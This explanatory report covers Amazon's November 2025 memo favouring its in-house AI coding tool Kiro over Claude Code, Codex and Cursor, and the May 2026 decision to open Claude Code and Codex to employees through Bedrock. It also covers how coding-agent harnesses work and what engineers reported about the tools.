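# Amazon's November 2025 memo favoring Kiro over outside AI coding tools, and its reversal in May 2026

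## Amazon, its coding tool Kiro and the rival tools

In November 2025 two Amazon senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, posted a memo on the company's internal news site. They named Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, as their recommended tool for engineers and wrote that Amazon did not plan to support more tools from other companies. Reuters first reported the memo in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed it. Many engineers preferred Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and in February 2026 TechRepublic described an internal backlash in *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. In May, Jim Haughwout, Amazon's vice president for software builder experience, told staff that they could now use Claude Code, and a week later Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Tangermann's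 *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, which relies on a staff note obtained by Business Insider. *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, by the software-industry writer Gergely Orosz (2026), had reported the reversal by May 7.

Kiro ran largely on technology from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, so engineers who asked for Claude Code instead mostly wanted different software around the same underlying AI.

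### How a coding agent works

A coding agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is the trained AI system, which takes in text and produces text or code but cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies instructions, files and tools, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, and sets limits on them. The term "harness" appears in the makers' documentation, including Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, though some researchers prefer "scaffold".

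The two parts work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for OpenAI's tool, and Anthropic describes much the same loop for its own. Suppose an online shop should ship orders of $25 or more for free, but an automated test of an order of exactly $25 fails. An engineer types "fix the failing test".

1. The harness assembles a prompt. Besides the engineer's request, it contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions in force and the folder in which the work takes place.
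2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The reply can be a final message to the engineer or a request for a tool. Here it is a request to run the tests.
3. The harness runs the tests, adds the output (including the error message) to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back.
4. The model's next replies are requests to search for the code that calculates shipping and to read it. The harness returns the contents each time.
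5. The model proposes an edit: the code has "more than 25" where it needs "25 or more". The harness changes the file, in some settings only after the engineer approves.
6. The model's output is a request for another test run. The tests pass, the model produces a closing message with no further tool request, and the loop stops.

Larger jobs follow the same steps but take more rounds, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. (A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies measure and bill usage in tokens.) Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and may use up the window. The harness usually deals with this by replacing the history with a summary, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear.

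The harness also affects cost. A provider can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, which makes long conversations much cheaper to run. Bolin recounts a bug that prevented this reuse because Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order between requests.

### Why two tools with one model behave differently

Kiro and Claude Code can send the same task to the same Claude model and still differ in which files go into the prompt, which commands the agent can run, when it must ask for permission and what gets dropped from a long conversation. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how updates to such tools, called harnesses, affect quality, leading agents differ mainly in their standing instructions, tools and handling of context. The study also mentions reports that developers train some models, including Claude,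 for use with particular harnesses. If so, a Claude model might do somewhat better in Anthropic's tool than in Amazon's, though that is a guess without a side-by-side test.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested how much a harness matters by keeping the model and tasks fixed and comparing two settings of one harness. The first gave the model the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the context window filled, and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems, the second setting raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The same change, without adjustment, also helped three other models.

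That is a large effect, but Lewis found it with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Careful handling of context should help most when the window is small, and Kiro now offers several models with windows of a million tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a smaller gap for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The amount of text going into the model differed about 65-fold between the two harnesses, and a company that pays by the token would notice that difference sooner than the 5.7-point gap in scores.

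Kiro's use of Claude is weak evidence for or against an engineer's view that Claude Code is better, because a different harness can make the same model work better or worse. Harnesses also change much faster than models, so an opinion of Kiro from November 2025 may not apply to the Kiro of May 2026.

### The five tools

Kiro is a development environment, a program for writing and testing code, with a built-in agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds and operates it, and sells it to outside developers whether or not they use Amazon's cloud. The first preview came out on July 14, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). The general release followed on November 17, with a version for the command line, according to the same outlet's *AWS launches Kiro into general availability with team features and CLI support* (2025). In GeekWire's *Amazon's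 surprise indie hit* and elsewhere, its makers chiefly advertise Kiro's ability to turn a request into written specifications before it produces code. At the time of the memo, Reuters described Kiro as relying "in large part" on Anthropic's technology, though not on Claude Code. Kiro now offers OpenAI's GPT models and open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Claude, according to its home page, *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*.

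Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's older assistant, is an add-on for common code editors that generates code, helps with debugging and answers questions. *Amazon CodeWhisperer to Q Developer to Kiro* (Soni, 2026) traces the history of CodeWhisperer, the earlier tool from which Q Developer grew. AWS is now retiring the add-ons and paid subscriptions in favor of Kiro and will end support on April 30, 2027, according to its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. The two products are hard to separate because AWS renamed Q Developer's command-line tool Kiro, as its *Upgrade to Kiro* explains, so some people became Kiro users by updating software they already had.

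Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and uses the company's Claude models. It began as a program for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and now also works through a desktop app, code editors and the chat service Slack. It can search a whole project, edit several files and run any command that the engineer could run in the terminal.

Codex is OpenAI's family of agents: one for the command line, one that runs in the cloud and one for the editor VS Code. They share a harness, whose code OpenAI publishes. The command-line version came out in April 2025.

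Cursor is a code editor with AI features, made by a startup that four MIT graduates founded in 2022. The startup released the editor in 2023, and its popularity led investors to value the company at $29.3 billion by late 2025, a figure from Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025). In August 2026, SpaceX was close to completing a $60 billion purchase of the company, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* (2026).

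### Bedrock, and Amazon's three roles toward Anthropic

The model that receives the harness's prompt in the second step of the loop can run on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from several companies for paying customers. A business can install Claude Code on its engineers' machines and direct the requests to Bedrock, so that Anthropic supplies the harness and the model while AWS supplies the computing and bills the customer. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025), published the same month as the memo, is a guide to this arrangement. Much of its advice concerns control: how engineers log in, how a company traces use to a particular person, and how it monitors capacity and spending.

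Amazon chose the same route for its own staff in May 2026. Tangermann writes that both Claude Code and Codex were to run on Bedrock. For Codex this isn't difficult, at least on the harness side, because Bolin's account says users can direct it to any service that follows OpenAI's request format.

Amazon is Anthropic's investor, cloud supplier and competitor. It had about $8 billion in the company at the time of the memo. AWS sells access to Claude through Bedrock, and Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* identifies AWS as Anthropic's primary training partner, the main provider of the computing Anthropic uses to train its models. Amazon's own coding tool, Kiro, competes with Anthropic's but depends on Anthropic's models. An engineer who leaves Kiro for Claude Code on Bedrock may keep using the same model on the same cloud, but Amazon loses a Kiro user and that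 user's feedback. This matters because Amazon practices dogfooding, the use of its own product at work partly to improve it, and the memo's signers asked engineers for feedback on Kiro.

### What Amazon's engineers used before Kiro

Amazon was pushing its developers toward an in-house tool before Kiro. For *Software engineering with LLMs in 2025*, Orosz (2025) asked six Amazon software engineers in mid-2025 which tools they used. All Amazon developers had free access to the paid version of Q Developer, and the company's leaders and most senior engineers kept reminding them to use it. The tool was disappointing at first, which Orosz attributes to its reliance on an in-house Amazon model. Amazon ended that reliance in April 2025, and the tool became much better. By mid-2025, about half of the six engineers really liked it.

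Six people is a very small sample for a company of Amazon's size, and Orosz does not explain how they were chosen. Their reasons are more informative than the proportion. Q Developer did well on AWS-related work, and it could use models that Amazon had trained on its own internal code, which no outside tool could match. In *Software engineering with GenAI in 2025*, the slides for a conference talk from the same period, Orosz (2025) summed up the Amazon interviews similarly, writing that developers used the tool "a lot" and that it was "pretty well" suited to coding in general.

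Amazon's engineers also already used Claude, mainly as a writing aid. Most used Anthropic's Sonnet models for documents such as product proposals and performance reviews, through internal access or through Bedrock. Amazon had also added Model Context Protocol connections to most of its internal tools and websites, which let engineers have an agent work with the ticketing system or their email. Anthropic introduced this standard in November 2024 so that AI tools can reach other software. Kiro, Claude Code and Codex all support it, so the connections did not by themselves tie engineers to an Amazon product.

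Amazon also appears to have considered an outside editor. In 2025 Business Insider reported that the company was in talks to introduce Cursor internally. Reuters relayed the report in a one-line alert, *Amazon is in talks to roll out AI coding assistant Cursor internally* (2025), and noted that it had not verified the story. Reuters also counted Cursor among the tools that the November memo would seem to rule out.

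### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | AWS releases Kiro as a preview. | SiliconANGLE |
| October 2025 | Amazon changes its internal guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use". | Reuters |
| November 17, 2025 | AWS makes Kiro generally available. | SiliconANGLE |
| November 2025, the following week | DeSantis and Treadwell's memo recommends Kiro to Amazon's engineers. | Reuters |
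| February 2026 | The press reports protest among engineers over limits on Claude Code. | TechRepublic |
| May 2026 | Amazon opens Claude Code to employees, with Codex to follow a week later. | Tangermann |

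## What the internal guidance said, from October 2025 to May 2026

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Amazon gave its engineers four sets of internal instructions on outside coding tools: the "Do Not Use" labels, the November memo, a rule about production code, and Haughwout's note. Reuters reported the first two and Business Insider the others. Most other outlets retold those stories, so several articles that agree may all rely on one leak. Leaks are good evidence of what managers wrote and when, especially where Amazon confirmed the text, but much weaker evidence of why they wrote it or what happened to engineers who ignored it.

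### The "Do Not Use" labels

In October 2025 Amazon changed its internal guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use" after assessing the tool for about six months, according to a memo that Reuters reviewed. OpenAI had released the command-line version of Codex only that April, so Amazon must have started the assessment around then. The decision was therefore probably not hasty, but some of the testing may have involved early versions, and coding agents change a lot in six months.

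Amazon has not published the assessment. The reviewers may have objected to Codex's security, legal terms, cost or code quality, or Amazon may have preferred not to depend on a competitor. Engineers would have seen the same label in each case, so although it is good evidence that Amazon told them to avoid Codex, it is not evidence that Codex was unsafe or worse than Kiro.

Earlier reporting suggests that such a review would look at data rights and security. Business Today (2024) described an internal policy in which Amazon warned that the companies behind outside generative AI services might claim ownership or licensing rights over whatever employees typed into them, including emails, internal documents and material on unreleased products. Coding agents make this worry more pressing because their harnesses routinely send source code to the model. According to the news digest Briefly's summary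 of a 2025 Business Insider story about Cursor, an Amazon HR manager was optimistic about adopting the tool but said it depended on "whether we can make it work in line with our high security bar".

Claude Code briefly had the same label. Amazon withdrew it after a reporter asked about it, according to Reuters, which gives neither exact dates nor a reason. Someone at Amazon may have applied the label by mistake and the reporter's question brought it to light. Or managers may have meant to exclude Claude Code but changed their minds when the press took an interest, since Amazon was a large investor in its maker. At the time of the November memo, Amazon had told its engineers not to use Codex and had withdrawn the same instruction about Claude Code.

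### The November memo

DeSantis signed the memo as senior vice president of AWS utility computing, part of the business that makes and sells Kiro. Treadwell signed as senior vice president of eCommerce Foundation, on the retail side. The two signatures made clear that the memo was for engineers across the company, not just those at AWS.

The memo said Amazon would continue to support "existing tools in use today" but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". Kiro was to be Amazon's "recommended AI-native development tool", and the memo asked engineers to help improve it.

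The sentences that Reuters quotes don't make clear what the signers meant by "support". At a large company, supporting a tool usually means paying for it, connecting it to the login system and the internal code, checking its security, and helping people when it breaks. A company can decline to do all that and still let an engineer try the tool, but it can also use "we don't support that" as a polite way of saying no. The quoted sentences contain no order to use Kiro and no list of forbidden tools, and "do not plan to" leaves room for a change of plan.

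The Reuters reporter inferred which rival tools were affected, writing that the guidance "would seem to preclude" the use of Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. For Codex, the October label is almost enough to support the inference without the memo. For Cursor, the inference is reasonable if the mid-2025 talks had not led to adoption before the memo. It is weakest for Claude Code, which may have counted as a tool already in use.

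The memo is the best attested of the four texts because Amazon confirmed it. That confirmation does not extend to the reporter's interpretation of the memo, and Reuters does not report that Amazon confirmed the October labels.

The signers explained the memo's purpose by telling engineers that "we use your feedback to aggressively improve" Amazon's products. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, also says that Amazon wanted to improve Kiro. This is believable, given Amazon's habit of using its own products internally. But a memo to staff contains the reasons managers want staff to hear, so we can't tell from it whether cost, competition or the relationship with Anthropic also influenced the policy.

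On December 17 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put DeSantis in charge of a new group that combined the team behind Amazon's own Nova models with chipmaking and quantum computing research, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). The same caution applies to treating this appointment as evidence that the memo began a larger plan for in-house AI. The quoted sentences mention no such plan, and they concern a tool that ran largely on another company's models.

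### The rule on production code

In February 2026 Business Insider reported a more specific instruction about production code, the code that runs in live products and services. According to the summary in The Times of India's *Amazon does not allow employees to use the AI tool that Microsoft...*, engineers were to rely on Kiro for production code instead of outside tools that Amazon had not approved, including Claude Code. Using Claude Code for this work required formal approval.

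Business Insider reported the guidance in February 2026, but The Times of India dates it to "last year", meaning 2025. It may have come before the November memo, after it or at the same time. An article that says Amazon tightened its rules in February has probably confused when the guidance was reported with when it was issued.

The meaning of "approval" is somewhat unclear. TechRepublic describes a process that teams went through to use an outside tool on production code, while Amazon's spokesperson described a process for seeking exceptions. These may well be the same procedure, but "exception" suggests that the default answer was no, whereas "approval" suggests that any team meeting the conditions could expect a yes. Many employees wanted Amazon to go further and approve Claude Code for everyone, so that no team would have to ask.

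None of the accounts of the Business Insider story reports how many teams requested exceptions, how many received them or how long they waited. Those figures would show more about the policy's effect than its wording does, because the rule was a formality if Amazon granted most requests within days but a real restriction if it granted almost none.

Some employees objected that Amazon had already cleared Claude Code. dev.ua's *Amazon engineers are outraged*, a longer retelling of the Business Insider story, reports that earlier internal instructions and memos described the tool as vetted by the security and legal departments for use on work projects. Business Insider obtained documents showing this wording, but dev.ua attributes the claim that Amazon later removed it only to employees.

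If the employees are right, the sentence may have been deleted for several reasons. The review may have covered only some uses, so the old wording was too broad. Anthropic may have changed its terms or its product, or Amazon may have raised its standard. Or managers may have wanted engineers to use Kiro and found the wording inconvenient. The employees who complained leaned toward the last explanation, and the timing makes it plausible, but the deletion is consistent with all of them.

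TechRepublic says security and compliance are central to Amazon's position because the company has to protect its own code and its customers' data, but it quotes nobody at Amazon to support this. In the statement that the Times of India reproduces, the spokesperson mentioned "stricter requirements for the tools used to develop production code specifically" without explaining them. The spokesperson then praised Kiro's effect on efficiency and said Amazon wanted all its employees to benefit from it. That argument for Kiro would hold even if Claude Code were perfectly secure. Security may still have been a real concern, but the statement is poor evidence for it.

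The quotations in dev.ua have gone from English into another language and back, so their wording needs some care. The article describes engineers avoiding "untested" outside tools, where the Times of India has "non-approved" ones. "Non-approved" is almost certainly closer to the original, because "untested" would mean that Amazon had never examined Claude Code, and the dev.ua article also describes a security and legal review.

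### How the memo and the rule became one story

Later coverage often confuses the memo with the separate rule on production code. Tangermann's article for Futurism, for example, attributes the limits on Claude Code to the November memo. The mistake is easy to make because, when Business Insider asked about Claude Code in February, the spokesperson answered partly by repeating the memo's sentence about existing and additional tools almost word for word. Amazon evidently saw the two as parts of one policy.

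The November memo from DeSantis and Treadwell was about which tools Amazon would support in future for any kind of work, while the other rule applied only to production code and included a way to ask for permission. The published accounts do not name the rule's author. Nothing that Reuters quotes from the memo shows the two senior vice presidents forbidding Claude Code by name.

Shortened quotations cause a similar problem. The Times of India's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding...* quotes the memo as "We do not plan to support additional third-party AI development tools" and describes Amazon as actively discouraging everything except Kiro. The quotation omits the opening clause, in which the signers promised to keep supporting tools already in use, so a freeze on new tools sounds like the removal of existing ones.

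### Whether Claude Code was an "existing" tool

The opening clause protected Claude Code only if it was among the "existing tools in use today". The sentences Reuters quotes do not list those tools.

There are decent grounds for thinking that Claude Code was one of the existing tools. Amazon had withdrawn the "Do Not Use" label before the memo came out. If the employees' account of the removed wording is accurate, Amazon had also told engineers at some point that they could use Claude Code on work projects. When asked about Claude Code in particular in February, the spokesperson said that Amazon continued to support existing tools, which would be an odd reply if Claude Code was not one of them.

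But the guidance on production code classed Claude Code as an unapproved tool. In one forum thread, about 1,500 employees backed a request for Amazon to formally adopt it, which they probably would not have done if they thought Amazon already had. The spokesperson's next statement, that Amazon did not plan to support additional tools, could equally have been a response to that request. According to dev.ua, an Amazon sales engineer also complained about having to sell Claude Code to customers when Amazon did not officially support it internally.

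The most likely reading is that Claude Code was in use at Amazon but not supported there. Engineers could have it on their machines and experiment with it, but Amazon neither promoted it nor cleared it for general production work. This fits nearly all of the evidence, including the spokesperson's careful phrasing, and would explain why engineers understood the policy differently. It is still an inference, and the list of supported tools that Amazon presumably kept in November 2025 would show whether it is right.

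### The May 2026 note

Haughwout told staff in a note that they could use Claude Code immediately and Codex from May 12, which dates the note to about May 5. Both tools would run on Amazon Bedrock, and employees would not need separate approvals. The offer covered all corporate employees, whereas DeSantis and Treadwell had addressed the company's "builder community".

Bedrock probably made it easier to drop the approvals. When Claude Code runs through Bedrock, the model that reads Amazon's source code runs on Amazon's own cloud, which eases much of the old worry about giving internal material to another company. Amazon can also identify who is using the tool, depending on how engineers log in. The deployment guide from HKU SPACE AI Hub, apparently a repost of AWS's advice to customers, compares several login methods. The quickest, a plain access key, takes minutes to set up but never expires,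 does not identify the user and carries a high security risk. A direct connection to the company's own identity system takes hours to set up, but it fully identifies each user and limits sessions to 12 hours.

But that guide dates from November 20, 2025, within days of the memo. It says customers could deploy Claude Code on Bedrock "in hours". Amazon therefore had a controlled way to offer Claude Code to its own engineers in the same month that it declined to add tools. Bedrock helps explain how Amazon could open the tool to everyone without case-by-case approval, but not why it waited until May. The likelier reasons for the timing involve money, contracts and pressure from staff.

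### What an engineer could do under each text

The table gives the most probable position of an Amazon engineer under each text. "Probably" marks an inference from the wording.

| Text | Try Claude Code on an experiment | Ship production code with it | Ask for a new outside tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Not Use" labels, October 2025 | No while Claude Code had the label; probably yes afterward | No while it had the label; unclear afterward | Yes: Amazon had spent six months assessing Codex, though it then said no |
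| Memo, November 2025 | Probably yes, though Amazon recommended Kiro | Not covered in the quoted sentences | Little point: Amazon did not plan to support more tools |
| Production-code rule, reported February 2026 | Probably yes | Only with formal approval or an exception | An exception was possible for production work, but the November plan still stood |
| Haughwout's note, May 2026 | Yes | Probably yes, with no separate approval | Amazon added Claude Code and Codex; there was no general invitation to propose others |

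The first column is less certain than it looks because it rests mainly on the spokesperson's remark that the stricter requirements applied to production code "specifically", which implies looser ones for everything else. The sales engineer in dev.ua's account wanted to use, demonstrate and build with Claude Code, none of which has to involve production code. Either that engineer faced obstacles outside production work too, or the rules were so unclear that people held back from things Amazon allowed. The Times of India mentions confusion among employees, which slightly favors the second explanation.

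### Whether it was a ban

Orosz writes that Amazon "banned" other AI coding tools and lifted the ban in May. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code, but the Company Keeps Pushing Its Own Tool* (2026) reports Amazon's position in February that there was no explicit ban on Claude Code, alongside employees' complaints. Some headlines were blunter than their articles. According to the Times of India's headline, Amazon was not allowing employees to use Claude Code, but the article's first sentence limits this to production work without formal approval.

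The word is fair for Codex. "Do Not Use" is a plain instruction, and the spokesperson's denial, as the press reported it, concerned only Claude Code. Engineers may have been able to get an exception for Codex too, but no account mentions one.

Amazon required approval to use Claude Code for production code and probably left other uses open. "Ban" is therefore too strong a word, except for the short time when Claude Code had the same label.

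Still, Amazon's denial depends heavily on the word "explicit". Most software engineers at a company like Amazon mainly write production code. An engineer who could use Claude Code for a weekend prototype but not for their team's service would have had good reason to call this a ban, especially if exceptions were rare. So whether "ban" is the right word depends on how many exceptions Amazon granted.

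The comparison with Microsoft somewhat supports the engineers' side. Microsoft sells its own coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but according to the Times of India, it had recently asked its engineers to test Claude Code alongside Copilot and give feedback on both. A company with a rival product to protect could therefore choose a more open policy, at least for testing.

### How far May reversed November

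Amazon gave up the most conspicuous part of its November policy, which was that it had no plans to support additional outside tools. Less than six months later, it was supplying two of them to all its corporate employees through its own cloud. Employees no longer needed separate approval to use Claude Code. The change was larger for Codex, which went from "Do Not Use" to generally available in about seven months. It is unclear from the accounts of the note whether Amazon assessed Codex again or decided that its old objections did not apply to a version running on Bedrock.

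Other parts of the policy survived. Kiro stayed the main tool, and Futurism called the decision "not a complete capitulation". The change extended to only two named outside products, and Cursor, which Amazon had considered adopting in 2025, was not one of them. As far as the published guidance shows, engineers who wanted some other editor were in much the same position in June 2026 as in December 2025.

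The biggest change was in how binding Amazon's recommendation of Kiro was. In November, engineers who disagreed with it had to seek approval before using Claude Code for most of their work. After May, they could ignore it. Managers may still have pushed their teams toward Kiro, which a note about access would not show.

Amazon's expectations of its engineers later moved in a similar direction. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes the code* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. The guidelines do not decide which tools an engineer may install, but an engineer whose managers care mostly about results has less reason to open Kiro just to be seen using it.

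## What Amazon's engineers wrote and said

Business Insider's February 2026 report on the production-code rule drew on Amazon employees' posts on internal forums. In one thread, about 1,500 employees endorsed a request for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code. Employees also argued that the rule hurt sales, slowed their work, protected a weaker product and came without an explanation. Amazon workers interviewed for Bansal's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (2026), which the Guardian published in March, instead doubted that AI tools were helping them much.

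### The thread

Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026) and the other retellings agree that the 1,500 backed a request, but they did not necessarily accept every argument that colleagues made for it. The published accounts quote only a handful of messages, which a reporter selected, so the quotations show only some people's reasons. An engineer could also endorse the request while liking Kiro, because adopting Claude Code did not mean giving Kiro up.

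Some reposts call the endorsements a signed petition. They may have confused the thread with an open letter from late November 2025, which warned that Amazon's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the earth, as Paoli reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (2025). Its signers ranged from Whole Foods workers to IT staff, according to Shibu's *Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (2025). They thought Amazon was pursuing AI too aggressively, whereas the people in the thread wanted an AI tool they considered better, so the two numbers can't be added together to show that 2,500 employees opposed the Kiro policy.

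Amazon's employees had asked for an outside tool before. Their requests prompted the 2025 talks about Cursor, according to the news digest Briefly, and a Slack channel about that editor had become popular. Those who endorsed the Claude Code thread therefore had some reason to think management might listen.

### Selling Claude Code without approval to use it

Some of the engineers who objected help sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock. One employee wrote that customers would wonder why they should rely on a tool "that we did not approve for internal use". The Times of India's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* attributes this to an AWS sales engineer, while other retellings mention only an employee. The sales engineer in dev.ua's account said that Amazon wanted as many customers as possible to use Claude Code through Bedrock, and that its sellers could hardly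 achieve this without working with the tool themselves.

Amazon replied that its stricter requirements applied only to production code. That resolves much of the practical problem, because a sales engineer could probably still prepare a demonstration. But customers considering Claude Code usually want it for production code. They will ask how the agent handles a large, old codebase and what a month of heavy use costs, and the rule made it hard for Amazon's sellers to learn the answers from their own work.

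The spokesperson's mention of "stricter requirements" strengthens the point about trust, because it suggests that Claude Code had failed to meet them or that Amazon had not finished checking. A bank that plans to let the agent edit its payment software would want to know which. Customers would have understood if Amazon had simply said it preferred its own coding tool, and nobody expects AWS to use everything it sells on Bedrock. AWS was meanwhile recommending a setup for Claude Code that "provides secure access", according to the guide that HKU SPACE AI Hub posted. Amazon's public defense of the rule therefore gave its sellers an awkward question to answer.

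The same reasoning gave Amazon a motive to favor Kiro, which it also sells. If most of its engineers had moved to Claude Code, customers could have asked why they should pay for a tool that Amazon's own staff had abandoned. So the sellers had a good argument for approving Claude Code, but not for ending the company's preference for Kiro.

### Whether Kiro slowed the work

Some engineers wrote that Claude Code was the better tool and that a weaker one would slow development. Secondhand accounts differ on how much better they thought it was. The Times of India's *Amazon does not allow employees to use the AI tool* says they preferred Claude Code "for certain tasks", while dev.ua's translated account says some called it far superior. If Claude Code was better only for certain tasks, Amazon might have needed only to allow exceptions for those tasks, but if it was far better at nearly everything,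 the policy would have slowed most development work.

None of the retellings includes timings, error counts or worked examples from the messages. They are good evidence that some engineers believed Kiro was slowing them down, but weak evidence that it was. The rule also made a fair comparison harder, because engineers without approval could use Kiro on production code but had to judge Claude Code mainly from experiments or personal projects, where the work is probably easier for a coding agent. Engineers with approval, or with experience from before the rule, could compare the tools better, but it is unclear how many of them took part.

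Amazon's spokesperson answered that the company was seeing "incredible improvements in efficiency and delivery from Kiro". In December 2025, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, had said at re:Invent, the company's annual conference, that Kiro had cut an 18-month project for 30 developers to 76 days with six, according to *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*. That is a reduction from 540 months of developers' time to about 15.

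Such a large number is hard to interpret. The 18 months were only the planned length of the project, and plans for software projects are often wrong. Garman also chose the example, presumably because it was impressive. Even if Kiro produced the whole improvement, Garman was comparing it with the original plan, not with Claude Code. Kiro may have made Amazon's engineers much faster while Claude Code would have made them faster still, in which case both the spokesperson and the engineers were right. Only direct comparisons of the tools could show whether that is the case.

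Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that they preferred Claude to Amazon's Nova models for coding, according to The Times of India. One AWS engineer said, "I didn't even know we had a model." Because Kiro ran largely on Claude, an engineer could dislike Nova and still be happy with Kiro.

### "Forced adoption" and the case for dogfooding

One employee wrote that Kiro's "only survival mechanism becomes forced adoption rather than genuine value". The reasoning is that engineers would choose a good tool on their own, so a tool that a company has to impose must be bad.

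This is a reasonable suspicion but a poor test of quality. Engineers tend to stay with tools they know, and a new product lacks features that its makers will add only once enough people have used it and complained. Kiro had been available for about four months when the memo came out. Its makers were adding features every two weeks, according to Constellation Research's *AWS' Kiro launches autonomous agents for individual developers*, so they could act quickly on a colleague's complaint. Few startups could hope to have thousands of professional users with enormous codebases inside their own company. Kiro didn't have to be the best tool already for this to help, because dogfooding is most useful while a product still has a lot wrong with it.

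The weakness in this argument is that dogfooding requires many engineers to use Kiro, but doesn't require them to give up Claude Code. Restricting Claude Code also makes the feedback worse, because Kiro usage stays high whether or not engineers like it. If engineers could switch tools freely, Kiro's makers would learn from those who switched that another tool did something better, and people who used both could say what it was. Microsoft asked its engineers to try Claude Code alongside Copilot, which would produce more useful feedback.

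Amazon could answer that if engineers had been free to choose, too few would have used Kiro long enough to improve it. That would justify a temporary restriction, and it is a better argument than any in the spokesperson's published replies. But Amazon would then come close to admitting the employee's point, since it would be assuming that engineers would have preferred another tool.

A Slashdot commenter who claimed to have worked at Amazon Games recalled an order to use Lumberyard, Amazon's then-new game engine, instead of established software, and hinted that the games had suffered. The story can't be checked, but it illustrates the risk that requiring teams to use an internal tool will delay their work, even as it gives the tool's makers feedback.

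Amazon would dispute the word "forced". The memo recommended Kiro, and an Amazon spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools." That doesn't settle whether a team that wants an AI tool can choose which one. Garman had confirmed at re:Invent that Kiro was now the standard AI development environment across the company, and engineers who wanted to use another tool for production code had to ask for approval. They could avoid Kiro by writing code without AI, but that was hardly a real option when management was pressing them to use AI.

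In late April 2026, days before Amazon opened Claude Code to everyone, Garman acknowledged, perhaps unintentionally, that developers care about having this choice. Garman, who heads the business that makes Kiro, said that developers in job interviews ask, "Am I going to be able to use Kiro and Claude Code?" CRN's *AWS CEO Says AI Not 'Taking Away Jobs'* reports the remark, which was part of an argument about employment, not about Amazon's rules. Garman was paraphrasing candidates, so the remark doesn't show how many of them ask about using a rival's product.

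### A decision without published reasons

Engineers also complained that Amazon had not explained why it withheld formal approval. Some found this especially frustrating because earlier guidance had apparently described Claude Code as cleared.

Amazon told engineers how to request an exception but not how it would decide. It may have had good reasons to keep the details of its requirements private, since a description of a security flaw in Claude Code could help attackers, and a contract with Anthropic might be confidential. But it could, without revealing much, have told its staff whether the problem was security, legal terms, cost or a wish to promote Kiro.

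Internal critics said the policy was a broad restriction rather than a set of controls matched to particular risks, according to TechRepublic. But Amazon had not explained its reasons, so the critics did not know which risks it had in mind and could not propose the right controls. If Amazon was worried about source code leaving the company, it could run Claude Code through Bedrock. If it was worried that an agent might run a destructive command, Bedrock would not help, and Kiro would need similar safeguards because it is also an agent. If Amazon mainly wanted more people to use Kiro, no technical control would have achieved that.

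### Developers who doubted the AI itself

Bansal spoke with more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees, including software engineers, a user experience researcher and a product manager. The Guardian granted them anonymity because they feared for their careers, and the article uses only first names.

Dina, a software developer in New York, said that Kiro often hallucinated and produced flawed code. She had to fix the code or discard all the changes and start again, which felt like "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". She and many of her colleagues did not think Kiro made them much faster. She gave the interview a few days before Amazon laid her off, so her criticism wasn't a reaction to losing her job.

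Lisa, a supply chain engineer with more than ten years at Amazon, found AI tools helpful in about one attempt out of three. She said that even the helpful attempts often contained problems, and that checking and correcting them with colleagues took longer than doing the task without AI. If that is typical of her work, the tools slowed her down overall. She objected to management's insistence on daily use, whatever the task, rather than to AI itself.

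Denny, a software engineer on the retail side, described a colleague who said an internal AI agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. In the code review, where other engineers check a change before it goes live, Denny found dozens of comments pointing out basic mistakes. The colleague may have been telling the truth, because an agent can save its user a week but take reviewers much of that time, so that the team as a whole gains little or nothing. Denny guessed that development would take as long as before, or possibly longer.

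MacLachlan replied that employees' experiences differ, but that "the vast majority of our teams" report getting a lot of value from their AI tools. The article includes no figures to support this. Half a dozen interviews are also too few to establish how common the complaints were, especially since people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter. The interviews are more useful for explaining how a tool could feel fast without saving time.

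They are also only partly about Kiro. Dina criticized it by name, but Lisa and Sarah, another software engineer, spoke about AI tools in general. Denny was also annoyed by "half-baked" tools that had come out of internal hackathons. The article's evidence that Amazon's engineers disliked Kiro therefore comes mostly from one developer.

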